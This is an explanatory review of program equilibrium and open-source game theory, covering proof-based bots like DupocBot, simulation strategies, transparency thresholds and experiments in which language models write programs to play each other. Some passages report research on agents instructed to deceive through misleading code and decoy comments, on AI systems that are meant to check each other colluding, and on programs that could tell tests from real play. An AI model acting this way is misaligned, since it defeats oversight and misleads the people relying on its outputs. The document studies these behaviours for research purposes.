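FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In its ideal form it can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could finish. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The limit has to be high, because ten characters, for instance, are too few to prove even that a program that always defects will defect.

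DupocBot is easy to predict against simple opponents. It can prove that a program which always cooperates will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It can't prove the same of a program that always defects, because it would be false, so it defects. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof rules never lead to false conclusions.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided that the length limit is large enough. This outcome is much less obvious, because A's copy cooperates only if it can prove that B's copy will, and B's copy cooperates only if it can prove that A's will. Each proof would seem to need another proof inside it, without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and both would defect.

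The circle closes because a proof can make use of the effect that finding a proof would have. Consider a sentence S that says: "If S can be proved, both programs will cooperate." Logicians know how to build such self-referring sentences in ordinary arithmetic. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S can be proved. A proof of S also shows that S is provable, and S says that in that case both programs will cooperate. Putting these together gives a proof that both will cooperate.
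2. Each program is searching for a proof of the other's cooperation. Each would find this one and cooperate.
3. So if S can be proved, both programs will cooperate. But that is exactly what S says, and steps 1 and 2 established it from the programs' code alone. They therefore amount to a proof of S.
4. Since S can be proved, both programs cooperate.

This argument is finite, so the programs can find it. It is an instance of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove that "X is provable" implies X, it can also prove X. Here X is the statement that both programs cooperate, and the implication holds because each program cooperates if it finds a proof of X.

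The same mechanism can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe CupodBot, a mirror image of DupocBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because a proof that they will defect causes them to defect. This happens even though CupodBot looks kinder than DupocBot, since it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent.

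Programs that rely on proofs can cooperate without having matching code. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

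Finding the proofs is difficult in practice. If a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a sensible program would try the most likely proofs first. A large neural network poses a harder problem because it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Without a proof, DupocBot would defect even if the network would have cooperated.

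### Cooperating on a simulation

A program can also determine what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. Suppose A's program runs B's program with A's code as input and copies the result. If B's program does the same, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end, so neither produces a decision.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops this regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If the probability is 0.1, each level of the simulation has a one in ten chance of being the last, so the chain contains nine simulations on average and reaches 50 only about once in 200 times. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that result, up to the real game, so two such programs always cooperate.

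The random cooperation is also a small weakness. A program that always defects would earn 5 points a tenth of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.4 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, a program that defects only some of the time can earn more than cooperating once the probability of outright cooperation exceeds one third, while one that always defects earns more only above one half.

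A simulating program is short and works on opponents whose code nobody can interpret. It can also cooperate with programs that use proof. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program returns whatever DupocBot does, so DupocBot is in effect facing a copy of itself, and the circular proof works as before. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulating program too, if its check on how opponents treat defectors tolerates occasional random cooperation. CliqueBot is compatible with none of them. Designers who want cooperation therefore do not all have to choose the same method, which makes cooperation much more plausible outside a single laboratory.

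Simulation is a problem again with three players, because each program has two others to run, and each of those has two more. With a stopping probability of 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the total can grow without limit. Running only one randomly chosen opponent does not always help. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can only punish one of them for the benefit of the other. If player 1's program simulates only player 2's and finds a defection, the result does not show whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating.

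Their solution is to fix the depth first. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds the game has. Each program then simulates the others in all the earlier rounds, so every branch stops and every program can detect which one defected first. This recovers almost every result that programs like CliqueBot can achieve. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation cannot recover all of these results without the shared random numbers.

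### Too many equilibria

Readable programs can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) explains that Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff players can reach in equilibrium, for programs without loops. Under his theorem, a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently and if each gets at least its *minimax* payoff, the lowest score to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, since the other player can always defect.

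This condition admits some very unequal outcomes. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only 40 percent of the time, so A averages 1.2 points and B averages 4.2. The players can sustain this outcome if each submits a program that plays its part when the other's code is exactly as expected and defects otherwise. A can't gain by switching to another program, because B's program would then defect and A would earn at most 1.

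Readable code can even support outcomes that are worse for everybody than ordinary play. Suppose A and B each hold 50 points, and either can spend 5 to destroy 40 of the other's. In the ordinary game, neither has any reason to attack. But suppose each submits a program that attacks with 50% probability if the other's program is the expected one, and always attacks otherwise. Each player then averages 27.5 points. Neither can do better by changing programs alone, because a player who submitted a peaceful program would face a certain attack and keep only 10.

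So the players have to settle on one of many equilibria, and they may disagree about which. In the dispute over 100 units, programs could enforce any split in the bargaining range, from 60 to 80 for B. If the two programs make incompatible demands, such as 75 for B and 40 for A, reading the code only reveals that they will fight. A could submit a program that reads B's demand and concedes, but if B expects that, it will demand almost 80. Researchers working on "safe Pareto improvements" look for commitments that would make such clashes less harmful to both sides, but the players would still disagree over the split.

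### How much must the programs see?

All of this assumes that each program sees the other's complete code. In practice, a company may let outsiders send questions to its model without showing them the model itself, or a rival may know only which family the model belongs to. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to cooperation as programs have less information about each other.

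They began with full sight and a library of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. The other six follow simpler rules:

- CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects.
- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies what the opponent does.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does.
- OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
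- EBot defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what each pair of programs would do and checked the proofs in Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, which settled an open question from Critch and colleagues.

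The outcomes for two pairs, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot, depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot only because DupocBot's search for a proof would fail against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that a search for proofs up to a certain length fails, using a proof no longer than that length. Nobody knows whether it can. The main results are based on the assumption that it cannot, in which case DupocBot defects against both programs.

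In this version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other lost 1. The equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in the first and always defected in the second. The third was a single equilibrium in which both cooperated 11 times in 18 and each averaged 1.5 points.

DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it with a probability of at least one ninth. It matters because a DefectBot earns nothing against it. If two thirds of the opponents are CooperateBots and one third are DupocBots, a DefectBot earns 3 points against each CooperateBot and 0 against each DupocBot, so it averages 2, the same as the cooperators. With any fewer DupocBots, it would earn more than the cooperators.

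Duclaux and colleagues then let the programs compete under replicator dynamics, the model of selection that Tewolde and colleagues also used. They started from 1,000 random mixtures, and every one ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot in 955 of them. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everybody except DupocBot and so raises DefectBot's score, 97.5 percent of populations still reached full cooperation. If the unsolved problem in logic has the opposite answer, the share for the original eight programs is 95.9 percent.

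For partial sight, each program received a belief about its opponent instead of the code, with a probability for each of the eight programs the opponent might be. The receiving program works out which of them it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. For example, if it would cooperate with DupocBot and TitForTatBot and the belief gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the total is 0.85. It would cooperate at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

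Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removed, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). The researchers blurred the view in two ways, by making it harder to distinguish programs that *act* alike or programs whose code *looks* alike. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

| Caution | Programs that act alike are blurred | Programs that look alike are blurred |
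|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With the first kind of blurring, a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling and cooperated about 20 percent of the time. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where this sort of cooperation would be collusion.

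The exact thresholds mean little outside this library of eight small programs. The sharp boundary is also less certain than the general trend, because it depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If that problem has the opposite answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges at lower levels. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

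A theorem in the same paper gives a more general reason to expect transparency to matter. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. Reading can therefore change these outcomes only if it reveals the facts that determine the other program's behaviour, no matter how much else it reveals.

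### Cooperating with similar programs

Seeing a single number, rather than the other program's code, can sometimes be enough to change the outcome. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each program see only a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. A cooperator gives the other player 3 points, and a defector gives itself 1.

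If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each player earns 3 points. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A's program cooperates 80 percent of the time. But any cut to A's threshold also makes A less similar to B, so B's program cooperates less too, in this case 90 percent of the time. A gains 0.2 points from its own defections and loses 0.3 from B's, which leaves it with 2.9.

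Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different the players are can, with a suitable measure, support as an equilibrium every outcome that is better for each player than its minimax payoff. A more natural measure, which treats both players alike and rates exact copies as most similar, narrows the choice of equilibrium. In symmetric games of the kind in the example, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, which removes much of the conflict over which equilibrium to choose. The theorem does not cover disputes between a strong party and a weak one, where equal treatment is itself in question.

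The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for full cooperation and −5 each for full defection. When two networks took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. The researchers then first trained other networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random networks. These networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation, but unlearned some of it once they began adapting to each other. Of 28 such runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77. This suggests that cooperation of this kind can survive selfish training, although these networks generally did not learn it without the preparation.

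### Is the program shown the one that runs?

Reading a program is useful only if that program then makes the decision. Otherwise, B could show A a copy of DupocBot and then run DefectBot. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) note that program equilibrium runs into difficulty when players can change their code after inspection or when the other side cannot inspect all of it.

Special hardware offers a partial answer. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a chip that runs code out of reach of the computer's owner. The chip can issue a cryptographic certificate that identifies the code inside, a procedure called remote attestation. A would read B's program, compute its digital fingerprint, and check that the certificate contains the same fingerprint. According to Schlegel and Sun, this is already practical for language models, because the protection slows them down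 by no more than 7 percent on one recent generation of Nvidia chips.

The protection is imperfect. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets from such chips by observing their timing or their use of memory. An attacker who obtained the key with which a chip signs its certificates could certify code that was not running. A must also trust the chip's manufacturer, so A still depends on an outside party, though one that does not have to watch the game or judge what the players did.

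Even a genuine certificate covers only the program. It does not show that B will carry out the program's decision, so whatever executes the moves must accept them only from the certified program. It also does not show what the program will do. If the program is a large neural network, A may have to rely on simulations, which can mislead if the network can distinguish a simulation from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, which they say deters cheating only if the program cannot tell tests from the real interaction.

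In a laboratory, researchers can avoid most of these problems by collecting both programs, showing each to the other and running exactly what the players submitted. They can therefore study how language models use readable code before anyone has solved the verification problem, but rival companies or governments would still have to solve it.

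## What do language models do when they can read each other's code?

The people who designed DupocBot and similar programs knew the theory of program equilibrium. A language model in an open-source game has to work out for itself what the other program does and how to respond, then write that response as working code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models predict a program's behaviour. They then had agents write programs to play against each other, and simulated selection among agents with different instructions.

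### Predicting what a program will do

The prediction test, SPARC, uses 239 programs from a public software library that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them make some choices at random. A model reads a program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds if its opponent does. The correct answers come from running each program against one that always cooperates.

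A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following its logic. The researchers therefore made two harder versions of the test, both with the code comments removed. In the "masked" version, meaningless labels replace the strategies' names. In the "obfuscated" version, random strings replace nearly every name in the code, including those of variables and functions, so a model can rely only on the program's structure.

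These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the 12 models:

| | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

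The better models lost only a few points when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic. Reasoning step by step helped every model tested both with and without it, and nearly doubled Mistral Small's score on the original code. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices. Some of those errors may be bad luck, because the "right" answer can depend on how the test run went. For example, a program with a 5 percent chance of defecting each round has about a 60 percent chance of never defecting in ten rounds.

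Playing an open-source game requires a harder prediction than SPARC does. A player needs to know how the other program will treat the player's own program, which may be very different from one that always cooperates. PrudentBot, for example, exploits programs that always cooperate, so the correct SPARC answer for it would be "no", but two PrudentBots cooperate with each other.

### Writing programs against each other

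In the paired games, the language model Kimi K2 played both sides. Each run had ten meta-rounds. In each one, each agent wrote a plan in prose and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten rounds of a simpler game, called the base game. Before writing the next program, each agent saw the full results so far and the opponent's previous program. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

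One base game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by picking up only coins of their own colour.

The instructions told every agent to maximise its own score, but they came in three versions:

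- *Selfish* agents received little further guidance beyond defending their score.
- *Cooperative* agents were to seek points in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary.
- *Deceptive* agents were to consider misleading the opponent where that would pay, including through the logic or appearance of their code.

Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally scored best against cooperative agents. Selfish agents did best overall in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which agents were paired. The selfish and deceptive agents took a few points from the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

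The instructions had a clearer effect on the programs the agents wrote. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, compare each new program with the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. GPT-4o judged only 9.9 percent of the strategies written after the first meta-round to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

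### Two ways to use the code

In this experiment, the model reads the opponent's previous program while it writes a new one, and the new program receives the opponent's current code as text when it runs. Only this runtime access lets a program respond to the code it is facing, as CliqueBot and DupocBot do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced the second kind automatically. Their software marks the input that contains the opponent's code and follows it through the program. A program that never uses that input scores zero. Suppose instead that a program counts how often the word "defect" appears in the opponent's code and defects if the count is above three. The mark passes from the code to the count to the decision, so the program gets a high score.

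The scores were highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply in both games. In that round, an agent has no earlier results or program to study, so its program can learn about the opponent before the first move only by reading the opponent's current code. The agent has both from the second meta-round on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon found that simple reciprocal rules work well. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, without reading the opponent's code. The agents dropped their code-reading routines, and their programs became simpler. In the Coin Game, programs became more complex over most of the run as their movement planning improved.

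It is also hard for a program to analyze another program's code during a match. The programs could not consult a language model while running, so they had to rely on ordinary tools for searching and parsing text. Human programmers have had the same trouble. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which Prisoner's Dilemma programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random.

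An opponent's code can influence a program even when the program's score is low. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent studied its selfish opponent's previous program and saw that it chased coins by a fixed rule. The agent's next program used that rule to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, then chose the move with the best result. This program would score zero because it never used the current code it received, even though its whole design came from the opponent's old code. If the opponent had changed its rule, the predictions would have been wrong.

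That agent also planned to disguise its method with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contains neither. This may be because the agent wrote its code in a separate step, under instructions that ruled out comments. So a test of deception through code should examine the submitted programs as well as the plans.

### Which instructions survive selection

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next applied replicator dynamics to a population that started with equal shares of the three types. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depends on the starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is cooperative and easy to write, whereas playing the Coin Game well takes planning that is harder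 to program.

A population of deceptive agents is stable if newcomers of another type earn less against deceptive agents than deceptive agents earn against each other. Two agents with deceptive instructions could meet that condition while cooperating in most rounds, so stability does not require everybody to defect.

The paper describes these stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but the approximation is loose. The simulation compares only three sets of instructions, and a fourth set or a better programmer might beat them all. It also treats average payoffs from a limited number of matches as exact, so a small error in one average could change which populations appear stable.

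### Repetition could explain the cooperation

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that language models may already have many of the ingredients for cooperative program equilibria. SPARC supports part of this conclusion, because a player would need to understand code to respond to it. The paired games support the conclusion much less, because the agents would have had good reason to cooperate even without seeing any code.

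A ten-round match against tit-for-tat shows why. A program that always cooperates earns 30 points, while one that always defects earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. A program that defects only in the last round earns 32, slightly more than full cooperation, but the same two agents meet again in the next meta-round and can respond. The matches behind the selection results in the Prisoner's Dilemma lasted 50 rounds, so reciprocity could affect scores even more.

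Language models often cooperate in repeated games even when they can't read each other's code, as they did in CoopEval. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, cooperated in nearly every round, no matter how much of the history they saw. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation, however, fell from 99 percent when it saw one past round to 25 percent when it saw 80. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that agents tended to cooperate over several rounds in two other games, one about sharing a network and one about how much to produce for a market.

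A smaller experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner has the same problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, using simple comparisons such as text searches. Two agents wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These results don't establish that the programs recognized each other as similar, as a sturdier version of CliqueBot would. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive, and two programs that only played tit-for-tat would also cooperate after every round of mutual cooperation.

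### The missing control

The missing comparison is the same game with the code hidden. The instructions, the number of rounds and the record of past moves would all stay the same, so any difference in cooperation would come from the code. Since the code enters at two points, a full comparison needs four versions:

| | Program receives the opponent's current code | Program does not receive it |
|---|---|---|
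| **Model sees the opponent's previous program** | The original experiment | Tests the value of studying past code |
| **Model does not see it** | Tests the value of responding to current code | Leaves only repetition |

If cooperation were as common in the bottom-right version as in the original, repetition would be enough to explain it. If cooperation rose only when programs received the current code, that would be good evidence of the conditional cooperation that program equilibrium describes.

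Another control would remove repetition by having each program play a single round and each agent face a new opponent every time. The new opponents are needed because, even with a one-round base game, an agent that meets the same opponent in ten meta-rounds can reward or punish it in the next one. Duclaux and colleagues have in effect run this control on hand-written programs, but nobody seems to have run it on programs written by language models.

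*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear baseline for such a test. Nine models played single-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and, as in CoopEval, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. If newer models began to cooperate in single rounds once their programs could read each other's code, repetition could not be the reason.

Their main experiment shows that another control may be necessary. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar it was to the other player. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and had switched fully to cooperation by 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, where it did so 70 percent of the time, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

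Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *p* and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one third. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. But a model that accepts it may cooperate for selfish reasons, and in their written reasoning the models mostly appealed to their own payoffs.

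An agent shown its opponent's code might likewise recognise a familiar style, conclude that it is playing a copy of itself and cooperate, even if neither program responds to the other's code. Kundu and colleagues found that models cooperated more consistently when they judged similarity themselves, from each other's answers and reasoning on separate test questions, and that they tended to rate each other as highly similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Researchers could test whether code has this effect by showing some agents a program from an unrelated match. If the irrelevant code raised cooperation as much as the real opponent's code, the agents would be responding to perceived similarity rather than to what the program does.

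One existing experiment did compare hidden and visible code, but in a setting where cooperation was impossible. In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *CodeClash* (2025), models improve their programs over 15 rounds of competition, normally without seeing the opponent's. The researchers also ran a version of one contest, Core War, in which each model could open the opponent's program from the previous round. Three models played ten tournaments against each of the others:

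| | Rounds won with code visible | Change from hidden code | Rounds in which the model opened the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 points | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 points | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 points | 52.9% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, and the model that gained most opened the code least often. Each model played only 300 rounds with visible code, and rounds within a tournament are not independent, so chance may account for part of these changes. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the code almost every time and had no measurable gain. Models with access to code don't always read it, so an experiment on cooperation should record both access and use.

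### Writing a best response to another agent's code

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses readable code to help agents coordinate. In most research on learning agents, a neural network encodes each agent's strategy in a form that other agents cannot easily interpret. In this paper, each strategy is instead a short program, and a language model acts as its approximate interpreter.

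Their method alternates between two agents:

1. The language model, here o4-mini, receives the code of one agent's strategy and writes a strategy for the other agent that should do as well as possible against it.
2. The new program runs in a test environment. If it crashes, the model receives the error message. If it works, the model receives a record of the game and the scores.
3. An automatic procedure turns this feedback into better instructions for the model, which tries again.
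4. The agents then swap roles. At the end, the method keeps whichever pair of programs earned the highest total score.

The researchers tried this on three games in which two players each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game is the hardest for agents that learn by trial and error:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
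| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome gives each player 11, but a player who tries for it alone may lose 30. The agents immediately reached the combined maximum of 22 in this game and the maximum of 6 in a simpler coordination game. They found the best outcome of the third game within one update.

Reading code probably wasn't what solved the Climbing Game. Suppose that B's first program plays 3. A's best response is also 3, for a payoff of 5. B's best response to that is 2, for 6, and A then does best by switching to 2, for 7. Now neither gains by changing alone, so two agents that only choose the best response to each other's code stay at 7. To reach 11, they must start with a move that leads there or look beyond the best response. A model that knows the payoffs can pick the highest one from the table without reading any code. Here too, a version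 with hidden code would have helped show whether reading it mattered.

The harder task was a grid world in which both agents had to stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same time. Some individual attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but average performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. Some updates produced programs that would not run, and the method kept the programs from the 16th update. Lin and colleagues say the results are not yet stable.

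The agents in these tasks had no conflict of interest, and the method depends on that. The model reads the other agent's code when it writes a program, but the finished program does not read that code while it runs. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any program that ignores the other's code is to defect, so the same procedure would lead two selfish agents to mutual defection. Keeping the pair of programs with the highest total score makes sense for a team, but a selfish agent would have no reason to accept a pair that gave most of the points to the other side.

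### Strategies in plain language

An agent's strategy can also be a text, such as the prompt that tells it how to behave. A language model can interpret the text directly, so nobody has to write a program that analyses another program. Glass tested this with a game in which one player, the dictator, holds 60 units of a resource and decides whether to share them equally or take everything. The other player, the recipient, makes no decision. Each strategy is a short document, and the dictator's decision may depend on the contents of the recipient's document.

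The players value each extra unit less the more they have. Sharing gives each player 3.43 points, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. The dictator would earn the most by taking if the dictator could not see the recipient's strategy and nobody else could see the dictator's.

Nine strategies played every possible pairing, in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Three strategies stood out at the top:

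- *Mirror* shares if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1 points.
- *Cooperation coalition* shares with cooperative strategies but takes from those that are too generous to selfish ones. It scored 59.0.
- *Chivalry* treats a recipient the way that recipient would treat someone who always shares. It scored 57.7.

The strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and the one that always takes came last with 40.4. Players had no history to draw on, so repetition cannot explain these results. The results also did not depend much on the judge, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78.

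Two Mirrors raise the same circular problem as two copies of DupocBot. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. DupocBot resolves this with a proof, whereas here the judge resolved it by choosing to share. A real dispute might have no neutral judge, and each party's own model would then interpret the documents, perhaps in that party's favour.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took everything from each other, even though both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. They differ in how they treat players who share with everyone. The coalition exploits such players because they help selfish strategies survive, while Chivalry punishes anyone who exploits them. Each punished the other because of what it read in the other's document. Transparency can therefore expose a disagreement over norms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

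Glass shows that a language model can carry out conditional strategies written in ordinary prose. It doesn't test whether agents that seek points would write such strategies, because these nine were fixed before play began. The game also has no offers or counteroffers, and no fight if the players disagree. The only possible divisions are half each or everything for one side.

### Bargaining remains untested

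No published experiment seems to have let language-model agents negotiate over a contested resource while reading each other's prompts or code. Glass comes closest on negotiating over a resource, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner come closest on reading code. Neither experiment requires the agents to agree on one of many possible divisions, the situation in which readable programs leave the most room for conflict.

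Bargaining experiments sometimes tell agents facts about the other side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told some agents the opponent's reservation price, but not its instructions. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents understood this information accurately and early, but did not reliably use it to get better deals. They often made concessions on points the partner cared about without asking for enough in return. Agents that could read an opponent's whole strategy might also fail to use that knowledge to their advantage.

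The grocery test would be easy to adapt because its agents already write one to three sentences about their bargaining strategy on each turn, which the opponent never sees. Researchers could reveal those notes in half of the trials and compare the prices and the number of failed deals. However, an agent that knew its notes were public could write misleading ones, because its later offers wouldn't have to follow them. Revealing the full prompt would be a stronger test if the experimenters ensured that each agent ran on the prompt its opponent had read.

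## Can the power to commit make conflict worse?

Contracts and readable programs help agents that would like to cooperate but cannot trust each other. The same ability to bind oneself can also start a fight. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and have to divide 100 units. Before they talk, each locks itself into a demand for either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they share what is left over and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 60, neither can back down, so they fight, and each ends up with a conflict payoff of 20:

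| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each agent does best to demand 60 if the other demands 40, and 40 if the other demands 60. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, and A and B prefer different ones. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken.

There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If B demands 60 with probability *q*, A's average payoffs are:

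- from demanding 60: 20*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 40*q*
- from demanding 40: 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 10*q*

A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens when *q* is 1/3. The same holds for B, so each agent demands 60 a third of the time, and they fight in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases. They average 46.7 units each, compared with 50 from an even split.

Misjudgement can make this much worse. A will demand 60 whenever it thinks B's chance of demanding 60 is below one third. If each agent puts the other's chance at 30 percent, both demand 60 and a fight is certain, even though each made the best choice given what it believed. Without the locks, they could still have talked, and either would rather have taken 40 than fought.

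### The race to commit first

If the agents committed one after the other, they would avoid the clash, but each would have an incentive to go first. Once B can see that A has locked in a demand for 60, B does best by demanding 40, because fighting would leave it with 20.

This race becomes dangerous when a commitment takes time to verify. Say B needs an hour to confirm what A has done. If A locks in its demand at noon and B chooses before one o'clock, B chooses without knowing A's commitment, as in the table. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource and discover only afterwards that the other has done the same.

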